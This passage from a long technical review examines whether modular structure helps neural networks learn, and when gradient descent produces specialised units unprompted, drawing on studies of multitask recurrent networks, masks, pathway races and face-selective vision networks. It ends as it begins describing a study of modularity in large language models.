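y(x) = (1/√k) × [y₁(U₁x) + y₂(U₂x) + … + yₖ(Uₖx)].

Here x is a list of m numbers, each U reduces x to a much shorter list, and each yⱼ is a function of one of these short lists. The modular network has the same form, with a small network in place of each yⱼ.

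The theory treats a network as a linear function of its parameters, as in the lazy regime. It assumes that a target with m inputs has about Ω²ᵐ free parameters, where Ω is a constant. Fitting the theory to trained networks gave Ω = 1.57, so each extra input multiplies the number of free parameters by about 2.5, and five extra inputs multiply it by about 90. The data an undivided network needs therefore grows exponentially with m. In a modular network, each module receives only a short list of numbers, so what it has to learn doesn't get more complex as m grows. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that the number of training examples a modular network needs doesn't depend on m.

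That claim is slightly too strong. For a target with one output, the result requires more examples than parameters, and more parameters than m times the length of a short list. The number of examples must therefore grow at least in proportion to m, though this is still much slower than exponential growth.

A bigger problem is that the theory assumes the exponential growth instead of deriving it. It supposes that an undivided network gains nothing from the target's simple form, and so learns a sum of six one-variable functions as if it were an arbitrary function of six variables. Only experiments can show whether real networks are that inefficient.

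In the main experiment, each target was a sum of functions, each of which was a sum of sine waves along a random direction in a space of two to nine dimensions. The number of examples the undivided networks needed grew roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of functions in the sum made little difference to their error, which fits Agarwala and colleagues' results well.

Modular networks that started from random weights did even worse than the undivided ones because, although they had the right structure, gradient descent failed to find the right directions for the modules. Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a search before training. The search minimises yᵀK⁻¹y to find directions along which small weights are enough to fit the examples. This quantity is closely related to the one that determines how many examples a function needs in Arora and colleagues' bound.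 After the search, the modular networks needed fewer examples than the undivided ones, although the number still grew with the number of dimensions.

On two other tasks, modular networks did better than non-modular ones even without the search. In one, each function depended on the distance from a point instead of the position along a direction. In the other, each input consisted of six small photographs, and the network had to classify all six in combinations of classes that had not appeared in training.

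| Network | Error on the distance task | Accuracy on six photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 1.30 | 42.6% |
| Modular, random start | 0.56 | 45.3% |
| Modular, after the search | 0.39 | 49.9% |

The photograph result is weak evidence for specialisation, because much of the modular network's advantage may have come from reusing one classifier. Its modules could pick out different parts of the input but otherwise had the same weights, so every photograph helped to train that classifier. The undivided network had to learn to recognise a cat separately in each of the six positions.

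### Undivided networks can exploit the same structure

An undivided network can also benefit from a target that is a sum of simple parts, provided that training reshapes its hidden units. Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning sum of diverse features*, proved this for sums of k polynomials, each along its own direction in a space of m dimensions. The number of examples needed is roughly

k × mᵖ⁻¹,

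where p is the lowest order at which the polynomials have any structure for SGD to detect. A lazy network needs about mʳ examples, where r is the polynomials' degree. With m = 100, k = 5, p = 3 and r = 5, that is 50,000 examples in the rich regime and 10 billion in the lazy one, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The proof assumes that the directions are nearly at right angles and that the two layers are trained in separate stages. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) found that the data requirement still grows only polynomially without separate stages, provided every part of the sum has the same shape.

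So undivided networks don't always need exponentially more data or training time. Boopathy and colleagues' networks could adjust their hidden units during training but still performed poorly, probably because the sine waves they had to learn oscillated quickly. Approximating such a wave takes a polynomial of very high degree, whereas Oko and colleagues assume a fixed degree.

Agarwala and colleagues' bound for a single function is compatible with all this, although the number of inputs doesn't appear in it. Their inputs have length 1, whereas a list of m independent values of typical size 1 has a length of about √m. If the list is scaled down to length 1, the weights must be √m times longer to compensate, which raises b, the length of the weights in the bound. For a power yʳ, the main factor in the bound, (b g̃′(b))², becomes r²mʳ, which grows as fast as the lazy requirement that Oko and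 colleagues cite. For a sine wave, g̃ is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. At a frequency of 2π, typical of Boopathy and colleagues' experiment, the factor rises from about 3 million with one input to about 3 trillion with four. These are only upper limits, but they are easily high enough to allow the requirements that Boopathy and colleagues measured.

The tasks also differ. Agarwala and colleagues' network performs one task at a time, selected by a code. In Boopathy and colleagues' sine-wave problem, every part contributes to every answer, and the network is trained only on the total. A hundred unrelated tasks with ten inputs each can therefore be easy to learn together, even though one composite task with a thousand inputs is hard.

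### The Domino effect

Modules can also save training time when one task is much rarer than another. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output the squares of two numbers, x and y. The value of x varied across examples, but y was 0 in 99% of them, so the network had little practice at squaring y. In almost all of 100 training runs from different starting weights, the network took at least about twice as long to learn y² as x². They call this pattern the Domino effect, in which one skill starts to improve quickly only when another is fully learned.

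They then split the network into two unconnected halves, one for x and one for y. In most runs, the two halves took about the same time, even though the split removed half of the connections.

The criterion for success, a mean squared error below 0.001, may have been lenient on the rare task. If Liu and colleagues measured the error on the same mixture of examples, a network that always answered 0 for y² would have an error of only 0.002. A stricter test could give a different ratio.

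The effect depends on the training rule. Liu and colleagues used Adam, a variant of SGD that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its slopes. Its extreme form is sign SGD, which moves every weight up or down by the same amount. Suppose the common task pushes a weight up with a strength of 1, and the rare task pushes it down with a strength of 0.1. The total is 0.9, so the weight takes a full step up, just as it would without the rare task. Later, when the network has nearly learned the common task and that task's push has shrunk to 0.05, the total is −0.05 and the weight takes a full step down.

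Plain SGD would move the weight by 0.9 units instead of 1 at the start, so the rare task would have some influence from the beginning. In a simplified model where each task has its own direction among 1,000 weights, Liu and colleagues found no Domino effect with plain SGD, but the time to learn the rare task grew in proportion to its rarity. With sign SGD, the rare task took about twice as long as the common task, however rare it was, and Adam fell in between. For very rare tasks, the rules that produce the Domino effect are therefore faster than plain SGD.

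Ren and colleagues' analysis of plain SGD supports the same conclusion. In their undivided network, a part of the target that is a tenth as strong as another takes about ten times as long to learn because its own signal is weak. The parts barely affect one another, so dividing the network would remove little interference. In Bullinaria's simulations, the benefit of modules also depended on the training rule.

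Even where the Domino effect is strongest, modules save a limited amount of time. A step of sign SGD moves each of N weights by the same amount, so the network travels a distance proportional to √N and learns one task in a time proportional to 1/√N. An undivided network that learns K tasks one after another takes a time proportional to K/√N. If K modules have N/K weights each and learn in parallel, they take a time proportional to √K/√N. Modules are therefore faster by a factor of √K, or ten for 100 tasks, which is useful, but an undivided network could still learn all the tasks in a reasonable time.

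In simulations with 1,000 tasks, however, a modular network had a higher error early in training than an undivided one, because it spread its resources evenly while the undivided network concentrated on the most common tasks. An animal that needs to learn a few common skills quickly might do better without modules.

Separate modules also can't use what other modules have learned. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a network on three parity tasks, in which it had to determine whether the number of 1s in a set of bits was odd or even. Two tasks used two bits each, and the third used all four of those bits. The network learned the third task soon after the other two. When the third task used four unrelated bits, the network took much longer to learn it.

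### The cost of discovering the modules

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their speed-up may have little practical use, because nobody knows in advance how to divide a complex task into skills. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) looked for a way to make a network learn the division during training. Their network had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, with each unit connected to every unit in the next layer. Each output was a random nonlinear function of just one input, so four separate channels would have been enough.

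With ordinary training, the network mixed the four inputs and then unmixed them. Adding random noise of constant size to the hidden units did not change this. But when the noise grew with each unit's activity, as it does in real neurons, the network divided into four modules.

Noise makes mixing signals less effective, because the unwanted signals have to cancel at the output. Suppose two hidden units carry information about input 2 and send +0.6 and −0.6 to an output that should depend only on input 1. Without noise, these contributions cancel and do no harm. Independent noise in the two units doesn't cancel, so removing both connections makes the output more accurate.

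Qian and colleagues then replaced the noise with a regulariser, a term added to the training objective that penalises something other than error. For each hidden unit, it multiplies the square of the unit's activity by the sum of its squared outgoing weights:

L = Σⱼ hⱼ² × Σᵢ wᵢⱼ²,

where hⱼ is the activity of unit j and wᵢⱼ is its weight to unit i in the next layer. A unit with an activity of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and 0.3 adds 4 × (0.25 + 0.09) = 1.36 to the penalty, and losing the weaker connection would cut that to 1. The regulariser produced the same four modules without any noise. Penalising the squared weights alone didn't, because a network can mix its inputs and unmix them again without increasing the total. Penalising activity alone did produce modules, but it left some units permanently silent.

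The network also found less obvious divisions. When it had to blend inputs 2 and 3 before applying the four functions, the first layer formed three modules, including one for the blended pair, and the later layers formed four. When the blending came after the functions, the network kept four channels until the last layer.

All this took a lot of data. Qian and colleagues varied the number of inputs, D, and measured how many examples the network needed before it became modular. The number grew exponentially with D. Their explanation is that the network has to find out which inputs each output ignores, and for that it needs several examples close together, to see whether the output changes when one input does. The larger the space, the more rarely examples fall close together. They estimate the requirement as

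N ≈ βD × (L/Δx)ᴰ,

where L is the range of each input, Δx is how close the examples have to be, and β is a constant greater than 1. If L/Δx is 10 and there are six inputs, N is more than 6 million. A learner that already knew the division could treat the problem as six one-variable functions. Every example would then supply a value for all six, so about ten well-spaced examples would do.

The exponential data requirement applies to a learner that assumes nothing about the target function. Partial knowledge of the target's form can greatly reduce it. Boopathy and colleagues' search came close to the true directions of a ten-dimensional target with only 1,000 examples. The search had to find those directions, but it was built on the correct assumption that the target was a sum of functions that each depend on a single direction.

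### What a ready-made division could save a brain

Salatiello (2026) argues in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* that designers should build modules suited to particular problems, because the No Free Lunch theorem implies that no single architecture is best for every problem. But the theorem applies to modular architectures too, so it gives no reason to expect modules to help when they don't match the problem. Boopathy and colleagues' randomly initialised modules, for example, did worse than no modules at all.

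If something other than learning gave a brain the right division, the brain could avoid the exponential amount of data or training time needed to discover it. How much it saved would depend on whether the division reduced each part's input. Separating sight from hearing does this, and anatomy already supplies that division because the eyes and ears have their own nerves. Faces and other objects, however, reach the brain through the same eyes. A face module would need less data for this reason only if it received a narrower summary of the image, and something would have to determine what that summary contained.

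A ready-made division could also let a brain handle combinations of inputs it had never encountered. Qian and colleagues tested this by training networks on a bell-shaped function of two variables, using only points where the variables had the same sign, and then testing them where the signs differed. Networks with a separate module for each variable usually did about as well on the new points as on the old ones, because each module had been trained on the full range of its own variable. Fully connected networks did much worse. But in a follow-up, two or three of 20 modular networks learned a different function that fitted the training points and failed elsewhere.

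The time saved by learning tasks in parallel also depends on dividing the network in advance, since the two halves of Liu and colleagues' network were separate from the first step of training. The saving requires a learning rule that produces something like the Domino effect too, and nobody knows whether brains have such a rule.

A brain that had to discover its modules by learning would need data and training to find them before it gained any of these benefits. It might still need less overall if it could reuse the modules for many later tasks. Qian and colleagues suggest that evolution did most of this discovery over many generations, and that growth now builds the modules before an animal has to learn with them. They didn't simulate evolution or growth. Their evidence is that a network needs a great deal of data to discover modules but little to use them.

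## Does gradient descent produce specialised parts unprompted?

Qian and colleagues' network mixed its four inputs and then unmixed them until the researchers added noise or a penalty. This fits David Plaut and John Bullinaria's view in the 1990s that gradient descent leaves processing fully distributed across the hidden units. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber point out in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) that people who design modules into networks have often assumed the same. But in later experiments, specialised units appeared in small networks that had no penalty on their wiring, weights or activity. Whether such units appear depends on the tasks, the form of the input, the kind of unit and the starting weights.

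### Twenty tasks in one network

Guangyu Robert Yang and his colleagues in Xiao-Jing Wang's group at New York University wanted to understand why the brain has multiple areas. They started with the intuition that doing many tasks requires specialisation, Yang said in the Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* (2019).

They trained networks of 256 recurrent units on 20 tasks like those that neurophysiologists give to monkeys. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus. In another, it had to respond in the opposite direction. Other tasks required it to compare two stimuli, sometimes after a delay. Stimuli arrived through two channels, which stood for two senses or two visual features. A code indicated which task to perform, and the networks trained on a mix of examples from all 20 tasks.

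To find out which tasks a unit contributed to, the researchers calculated its "task variance", the amount its activity varied across the stimuli in a task. A unit whose activity is the same for every stimulus has a task variance of zero and carries no information about the stimulus. When they grouped units with similar variances across the 20 tasks, they found about 15 clusters in a typical network. They then silenced each cluster in turn. One mattered for the tasks that required a response in the opposite direction, and two others each mattered for decisions about stimuli in one channel. The clusters therefore corresponded to processes shared by several tasks, rather than to individual tasks.

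The clearest division appeared in a pair of tasks where both channels carried evidence and the task code determined which channel to ignore. One group of units handled the first channel, another handled the second, and a third made the decision in both tasks. Silencing the first group stopped the network from performing the task that relied on the first channel but left the other decision tasks intact. Silencing the second group did the same for the task that relied on the second channel, and silencing the third impaired every decision task. The network could ignore the irrelevant channel because connections from the task code strongly inhibited the group that handled it, and the two channel groups also inhibited each other.

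So SGD (here, the Adam variant) can produce a double dissociation in a network that begins with no divisions. These networks became functionally specialised without training having to remove any connections.

### The activation function

Yang and co-workers then trained 256 networks, varying the activation function (the rule that converts a unit's total input into its activity), the architecture, the starting weights, and the strength of penalties on weights and activity. The activation function had by far the largest effect on the number of clusters.

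| Activation function | Possible activity | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ) | Above 0, no upper limit | More than five clusters |
| ReLU, max(0, x) | 0 or above, no upper limit | More than five clusters |
| Tanh | Between −1 and 1 | Two clusters |
| Rectified tanh, max(0, tanh x) | Between 0 and 1 | Two clusters |

More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU units had over five clusters, while about 80% of those with the other two functions had two. Two was the smallest number the clustering method could return, so many of these networks may have had no real clusters. The penalties had much less effect, which suggests that they didn't produce the specialisation.

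Nobody had an explanation for the difference. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* later reported that clusters of units carried out reusable steps, such as remembering a direction, when activity could not be negative. But rectified tanh also rules out negative activity, and it seldom produced clusters in the earlier study, so the lack of an upper limit on activity seems to matter too. The comparison is imperfect, because the only recurrent networks with tanh or rectified tanh that learned all 20 tasks had a more complicated architecture with built-in gates.

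A more recent model of economic choice has excitatory and inhibitory units and performs five tasks. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports that every trained network had a cluster active in all the tasks and other clusters that mattered mainly for one or two of them. The paper's clustering method also could not return fewer than two clusters, but the mix of shared and specialised units is similar to what Yang and co-workers found.

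### The order of training

The same tasks can produce mixed selectivity instead if a network learns them one after another. Yang and co-workers compared a unit's variances in two tasks, V_A and V_B, using the ratio

(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B).

The ratio is 1 for a unit that matters only for task A, −1 for one that matters only for task B, and 0 for one that matters equally for both. After mixed training on the pair of tasks with an irrelevant channel, the units formed three groups, near 1, 0 and −1. The researchers then trained other networks on the tasks in sequence, with a regulariser that discouraged changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and most units had ratios near 0. Recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys performing similar tasks also showed a single broad group around 0.

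Yang and co-workers suggest that adult brains learn new tasks in roughly this protected, sequential way, but acquire their specialised circuits through evolution and development. The match with the monkeys is suggestive, but the researchers had to make the decisions much easier before the networks could learn them in sequence. The mixing also came from a training method that protects old weights, so sequential training may not always have this effect.

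Agarwala and colleagues' theorems assume mixed training. In Yang and co-workers' experiments, mixed training produced more specialisation than protected sequential training. An undivided network trained under the theorems' conditions may therefore learn all its tasks and still develop specialised parts.

### Specialised parts that do the same job twice

Two tasks can use the same unit but different connections to and from it, so clusters of units don't fully show what the tasks share. Csordás and colleagues therefore looked for specialised weights. They trained a network normally, froze its weights, then learned a mask that kept the weights needed for one task and removed the rest.

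Each weight has a number lᵢ, and the mask keeps the weight with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˡⁱ). All the probabilities start at 0.9. Gradient descent then adjusts these numbers to reduce

error on the chosen task + α × Σ lᵢ,

where α sets the pressure to remove weights. A weight that makes no difference to the task drifts towards removal, while the error term holds on to a useful one. During this training, the mask keeps or removes each weight completely, because partial values would change the weights and might create a function the network had never learned. (Like a hard threshold, this choice has no slope, so the method uses that of a smooth approximation.) At the end, the mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half.

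In the first experiment, a network had to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and a task code specified which one to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues saw this as some bias towards specialisation, though perhaps not enough to prevent interference. The overlap was low partly because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights.

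In the second experiment, a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. One adding circuit could have served both pairs, at least when they were presented one at a time. These are the results for a feedforward network, tested on one pair at a time:

| Weights kept | Accuracy on first pair | Accuracy on second pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the first pair's mask | 100% | 1% |
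| All except those in the first pair's mask | 20% | 94% |

The network had learned addition twice, in almost separate sets of weights. Recurrent networks separated the pairs even more sharply. Training a mask is a kind of learning, so it might find a set of weights that can do the task but that the full network doesn't rely on. The last row of the table shows that the network did rely on these weights, because removing them ruined one sum and barely affected the other.

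A third experiment used handwritten digits with their pixels scrambled differently for each task. A network could handle a new task by learning to unscramble the pixels in its first layer and reusing all its later layers. Csordás and colleagues gave the network a fresh first layer for each task, but it still reused few of its old weights until it ran out of free ones.

Their explanation is that reusing a circuit requires routing, which means bringing it different inputs in the same format and sending its results to different places. An ordinary network has to route with the same kind of weights it uses to compute, and gradient descent seldom finds weights that do this. Weight sharing in these experiments depended more on whether tasks had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same computation.

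This kind of specialisation wastes data because each copy of the adding circuit learns only from its own pair. A double dissociation between two parts doesn't show that they perform different computations.

### Why the form of the input matters

Tasks with the same inputs and outputs may still need separate hidden units. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) studied tasks in which the right response to a stimulus depends on the context. They found that networks developed explicit modules (groups of units active in only one context) when the input was low-dimensional.

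In a low-dimensional input, each variable has its own effect on the input units, regardless of the other variables' values, while in a high-dimensional input, each combination of values has its own pattern. For example, suppose a shopper sees fruit that is ripe (r = 1) or unripe (r = −1) and large (s = 1) or small (s = −1). The shopper should take ripe fruit for a snack (c = 1) and large fruit for a display (c = −1), so the correct answer is r in the first context and s in the second.

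With a low-dimensional input of ripeness (r), size (s) and context (c), a single output unit can't solve this problem without hidden units. In the snack context, it has to respond more strongly to a small ripe fruit than to a large unripe one, so its weight for ripeness must be greater than its weight for size. In the display context, it has to respond more strongly to the large unripe fruit, which requires the reverse. The context input can raise or lower both responses together, but it can't change which is stronger.

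Two hidden ReLU units are enough to solve it:

h₁ = max(0, r + c), h₂ = max(0, s − c), output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.

In the snack context, s − c is never above 0, so h₂ is 0. h₁ is 2 for ripe fruit and 0 for unripe fruit, which makes the output 1 or −1. In the display context, h₁ is 0 and h₂ responds to size in the same way. Setting h₁ to 0 ruins the snack choices but doesn't affect the display choices, so each unit is a module.

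Now suppose the input is high-dimensional, with eight input units, one for each combination of ripeness, size and context, and only one on at a time. The network can solve this problem without hidden units by giving each input unit a weight to the output unit of 1 if the answer for that combination is yes and −1 if it is no. If the network does have a hidden layer, that layer only needs to keep the combinations distinguishable, so it doesn't have to separate the contexts.

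The high-dimensional code needs twice as many input units for each yes-or-no variable added, so three variables require eight units and ten require 1,024. It also generalises poorly, because training on one combination of values does not change the weight for any other.

Johnston and Fusi tested networks with 200 hidden units on three variables relevant to the decision, four irrelevant ones and two contexts. They mixed low-dimensional and high-dimensional input in different proportions and trained each network on between one and 20 tasks per context. When the input was mostly low-dimensional, explicit modules appeared regardless of the number of tasks. When it was strongly high-dimensional, networks that learned only a few tasks had no modular structure, while those that learned more had implicit modules, in which each context uses its own patterns of activity across the same units.

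For example, suppose two units rise and fall together in one context and move in opposite directions in another. An output unit that adds their activities responds only in the first context, and one that subtracts them responds only in the second. The two signals do not interfere, but each depends on both units, so silencing either unit damages both signals. Implicit modules therefore prevent some interference, but they do not divide the network into parts that can be removed separately.

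### Which division does a network find?

Context isn't always the only useful way to divide a problem. The fruit problem also becomes solvable without mixing if one group of units handles large fruit and another handles small fruit. But this might not work for a second task in the same contexts. Johnston and Fusi calculated how many alternatives of this kind survive as tasks accumulate, assuming that each task depends on a single variable in each context. With three decision variables, the expected number after P tasks is

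3 × (2/3)ᴾ.

That is two alternatives after one task but only about 0.05 after ten. Dividing by context always works, so learning more tasks makes it more likely that no other division does.

This count can't fully explain the explicit modules, because they appeared even in networks that learned one task. Johnston and Fusi argue that learning speed also matters. They trained separate networks on the low-dimensional and high-dimensional parts of each input and compared how fast the error fell. Explicit modules began to disappear from the full network at about the blend where the error started to fall faster for the high-dimensional part. Adding irrelevant variables slowed learning from the high-dimensional part, and explicit modules then survived in a wider range of blends.

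The account might explain why neurons in some brain regions specialise by context while those in others show mixed selectivity. Johnston and Fusi compare their explicit modules to recordings from the parietal cortex of mice and note that activity in the frontal cortex is often high-dimensional. A later version of the work, *When and why modular representations emerge*, extends the result to other complex behaviour, and modules again appear only with low-dimensional input. Experimenters can test the account by recording a brain region's input before training an animal and measuring whether it is low-dimensional.

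### How starting weights decide

The starting weights alone can make one solution faster to learn than another. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) analysed this effect in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, using a network with two hidden neurons, one output and no activation function. Each hidden neuron is a pathway from input to output, and both can learn the same feature, a pattern in the input that predicts the output. In this study, specialisation means that one neuron learns the whole feature while the other stays inactive.

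Let w be the list of a neuron's incoming weights and h its outgoing weight. Jarvis and colleagues define the neuron's weight imbalance as

λ = h² − |w|²,

where |w| is the length of w. Gradient descent with small steps leaves λ unchanged, because each update adds the same amount to h² and |w|². The imbalance at the start of training therefore lasts until the end.

The strength of a pathway, ω, is the product of its outgoing weight and its incoming weight along the feature. If the input variables are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the incoming weights point along the feature, the equations of the model give

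rate of change of ω = η × (s − ω₁ − ω₂) × √(λ² + 4ω²),

where η is the learning rate, s is the strength the network needs in total, and ω₁ and ω₂ are the strengths of the two pathways. The first bracket is the part of the feature that neither pathway has learned yet. The square root makes a pathway with a large imbalance learn faster. As a pathway approaches full strength, the square root approaches √(4s² + λ²), the constant that sets the speed in Jarvis and colleagues' solution.

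Suppose both neurons start with incoming weights of 0, and their outgoing weights are 1 and 0.1. The imbalances are then 1 and 0.01. Because both strengths start at 0, they stay in the same ratio as the imbalances under the equation, so the first neuron learns 99% of the feature and the second learns 1%. If both outgoing weights had been 1, each neuron would have learned half. A tenfold difference in one starting weight is therefore enough to produce a specialised solution instead of a shared one, even with the same data and final output.

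Jarvis and colleagues describe this as a race between pathways. A pathway's "escaping time" is when it starts to learn noticeably, and its "hitting time" is when it has nearly reached its final strength. The network specialises if the faster pathway's hitting time comes before the slower one's escaping time. As the faster pathway learns, it leaves less for the slower one to learn, which keeps delaying the slower one's escape.

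Earlier work had suggested that networks with sigmoid-shaped activation functions specialise and ReLU networks do not. Jarvis and colleagues chose starting weights that produced the reverse. In networks with two hidden units, inequality between the outgoing weights influenced specialisation most, whichever activation function the units used. This result is compatible with the importance of activation functions in the 20-task networks, because Yang and co-workers compared only two schemes for the starting weights and did not vary this inequality. The two studies also measured different things, since a neuron that learns a whole feature may still serve several tasks.

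The overall size of the starting weights also matters because it helps determine whether training is lazy or rich. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* reports that image networks trained in the rich regime developed separate patterns of activity for different contexts, while lazy ones did not distinguish the tasks in any hidden layer. Johnston and Fusi also found that larger starting weights shifted the blend of inputs at which explicit modules disappeared, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

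Specialisation in one task can affect how a network learns the next. If one neuron has learned the first task and another is idle, the network can use the idle one for the second. Jarvis and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation, a regulariser that estimates each weight's importance to the first task and penalises changes to the important weights. In a specialised network, a penalty of suitable strength protected the first task and still let the network learn the second. When the neurons shared the first task, they all seemed equally important, so a strong penalty blocked new learning and a weak one allowed forgetting.

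These results come mainly from very small networks trained on random inputs. Jarvis and colleagues also ran what they call a preliminary test on a larger image model. When they made its starting weights more unbalanced, its units separated features such as shape and colour somewhat better.

### Races between pathways

Deeper pathways make the competition more one-sided. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, in *Learning Dynamics in Deep Networks with Multiple Pathways*, derived equations for networks in which several separate pathways run from the input to a common output. If all D layers of a pathway have the same strength q for some feature, the equations reduce to

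rate of change of q ∝ qᴰ⁻¹ × (S − Ω),

where S is the strength the feature needs and Ω is the total strength of all the pathways. A pathway contributes qᴰ to that total.

Suppose there are two pathways, every layer starts at 0.2 in one and 0.1 in the other, and the feature needs a strength of 1. Solving the equation gives these final shares:

| Layers in each pathway | Share of stronger pathway | Share of weaker pathway |
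|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

With one layer, both pathways learn at the same speed, so their small initial difference stays small. With three layers, the speed depends on q², so the stronger pathway starts out learning four times as fast in each layer and its lead keeps growing. Shi and colleagues found the same tendency in simulations with tanh and ReLU units.

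The theory explains why a single pathway may come to represent a feature, but not why all the features useful for one task would end up in the same pathway. Each feature is learned in a separate race between the pathways, so chance differences in the starting weights could put half of the features for recognising faces in one pathway and half in the other. The pathways were also separate from the start. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) studied another set of toy networks and found that structural modularity does not generally guarantee functional specialisation.

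Gated deep linear networks connect these races to the tasks a network learns. Their pathways switch on for some inputs and off for others, and each pathway is linear while it is on. ReLU units also switch off for some inputs, so *Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine* maps groups of units in ReLU networks onto the pathways of a gated linear network. According to Johnston and Fusi, earlier work by Andrew Saxe and co-authors showed that when a network performs one context-dependent task with low-dimensional input, a modular solution is learned fastest and so comes to dominate.

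Suppose a network learns two equally common tasks, with one pathway that is on for both and two specialised pathways that are each on for only one. If a feature should push the output up by 1 in both tasks, the shared pathway receives an average training signal of 1. Each specialised pathway is on half the time and receives only 0.5, so the shared pathway learns faster. If the feature should push the output up by 1 in one task and down by 1 in the other, the shared pathway's signals cancel to 0. Each specialised pathway still receives a signal of size 0.5, so the specialised pathways learn faster.

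This fits the division in Yang and co-workers' networks, where separate units selected the relevant channel and shared units made the decision. It is also compatible with the duplicated adding circuits. The two sums had different inputs and outputs, so a shared circuit would first have needed the right routing, and it had no early advantage over separate circuits during training.

### When learning alone is enough

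Gradient descent is most likely to produce specialised units when tasks require different responses to the same inputs, training mixes those tasks, and the input does not already separate every combination. Units that can switch off and have no upper limit on their activity also seem to help, as do small or unequal starting weights. None of these conditions guarantees specialisation, and researchers have not tested them all together.

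Gradient descent tends to leave processing shared or mixed when tasks need the same response, when a high-dimensional input makes them easy to solve without rearranging the hidden units, or when training stays in the lazy regime. Qian and colleagues' network probably mixed its inputs because it had to produce all four outputs on every example, so there was no context in which switching off some units would help, and because later layers could undo the mixing without penalty.

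The older view was therefore too general. Learning can create specialised parts without any penalty. They appear because the specialised solution is quicker to reach from the starting weights, or because the tasks conflict. This doesn't support the learnability explanation, because some of Yang and co-workers' networks learned all 20 tasks without developing clear clusters. Specialisation was common in networks trained on those tasks, but they could be learned without it.

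## Do large trained networks divide their work as the brain does?

The networks discussed so far were mostly small, and they learned artificial tasks such as adding numbers or ignoring one of two channels. Larger networks are easier to compare with the brain because they learn tasks that people also do, such as recognising faces, making verbs agree with their subjects and working out what someone believes.

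### Faces and objects in one vision network

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) tested whether a separate system for faces could result from learning to recognise things in general. They used convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and combine the results over many layers. They trained some networks to recognise faces, some to recognise objects, and some to recognise both.

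Networks trained to recognise objects did badly at telling people apart, and vice versa. The features that distinguish a kettle from a bicycle are evidently of little use for distinguishing two people, so a network that learns both tasks needs both kinds of feature, though it could still spread them across the same units.

To test whether the network had separated the two tasks, Dobs and colleagues silenced the units that contributed most to face recognition and, separately, those that contributed most to object recognition, measuring performance on both tasks each time. Silencing the most important units for a task is bound to harm that task, so the informative result is the effect on the other one. Silencing each set mainly harmed the task it contributed to most, which means the network had separated into one system for faces and another for objects, although nothing in its design required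 this.

The separation was only partial because the early stages did general visual processing and only the final stages had parts dedicated to faces, as in the brain, according to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*. Dobs and colleagues also found separate systems for other categories, including food and cars, but the separation was weaker than for faces. Faces therefore seem to be at one end of a range rather than a special case.

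### From "what an optimised network does" to "why brains do it"

*Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains* (Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs, 2023) turns this kind of experiment into a general method. Researchers train a network on a task that people perform, then check whether it shares some property of human behaviour or brain activity. If it does, people may have that property because it helps with the task. By this reasoning, brains have a separate face system because, as Kanwisher told MIT News, "that is what an optimized solution looks like".

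The experiment shows that a network can acquire a face system without an innate one. But "optimised" can mean either that an optimisation procedure produced the solution or that no other solution works as well, and the lesion test supports only the first meaning. Csordás and colleagues' network learned addition twice, but this doesn't show that two adding circuits are better than one. To show that separating faces from objects helps, researchers would have to stop a network from separating them and find that it performs worse or learns more slowly.

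*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports face-selective units in networks that still have random weights, so a unit's selectivity for faces is weak evidence that training gave it that function. The lesion test is better evidence because it measures how much a learned skill depends on the units.

Optimisation for the task also does not explain why the face area is in roughly the same place in nearly everyone. *What Matters in Branch Specialization?* suggests a possible answer. Networks with two branches that met only at the output were trained to report the angle and average colour of small striped patterns. One branch was convolutional, which suits detecting edges, and the other was fully connected, which suits averaging. In all ten runs, the convolutional branch learned the angle task and the other branch learned the colour task. Silencing the fully connected branch left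 the error on angle at 0.0074, while silencing the convolutional branch raised it to 0.3367, the same as silencing both.

Two identical branches also specialised when trained on angle and size, though less completely. Specialisation therefore did not require built-in differences, but those differences made it predictable which branch would specialise in what. If the same is true of brains, a region that does the same job in almost everyone probably has built-in features that suit it to that job.

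In the same study, each branch still took over one task when training switched between the two tasks after every pass through the data, but both branches contributed to both tasks when it switched after every ten passes. General-purpose brain regions might similarly handle the tasks that people practise in infrequent blocks. However, the intact network's error on angle was also much higher with the slower switching (0.0835 compared with 0.0065), so incomplete learning may explain part of the difference.

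### Forty-six tasks in six language models

In all these experiments, researchers gave the network a short list of tasks. Large language models initially learn only one task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, so any division between, say, grammar and arithmetic has to come from the text and the training.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such divisions in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, and none had a built-in division into experts.

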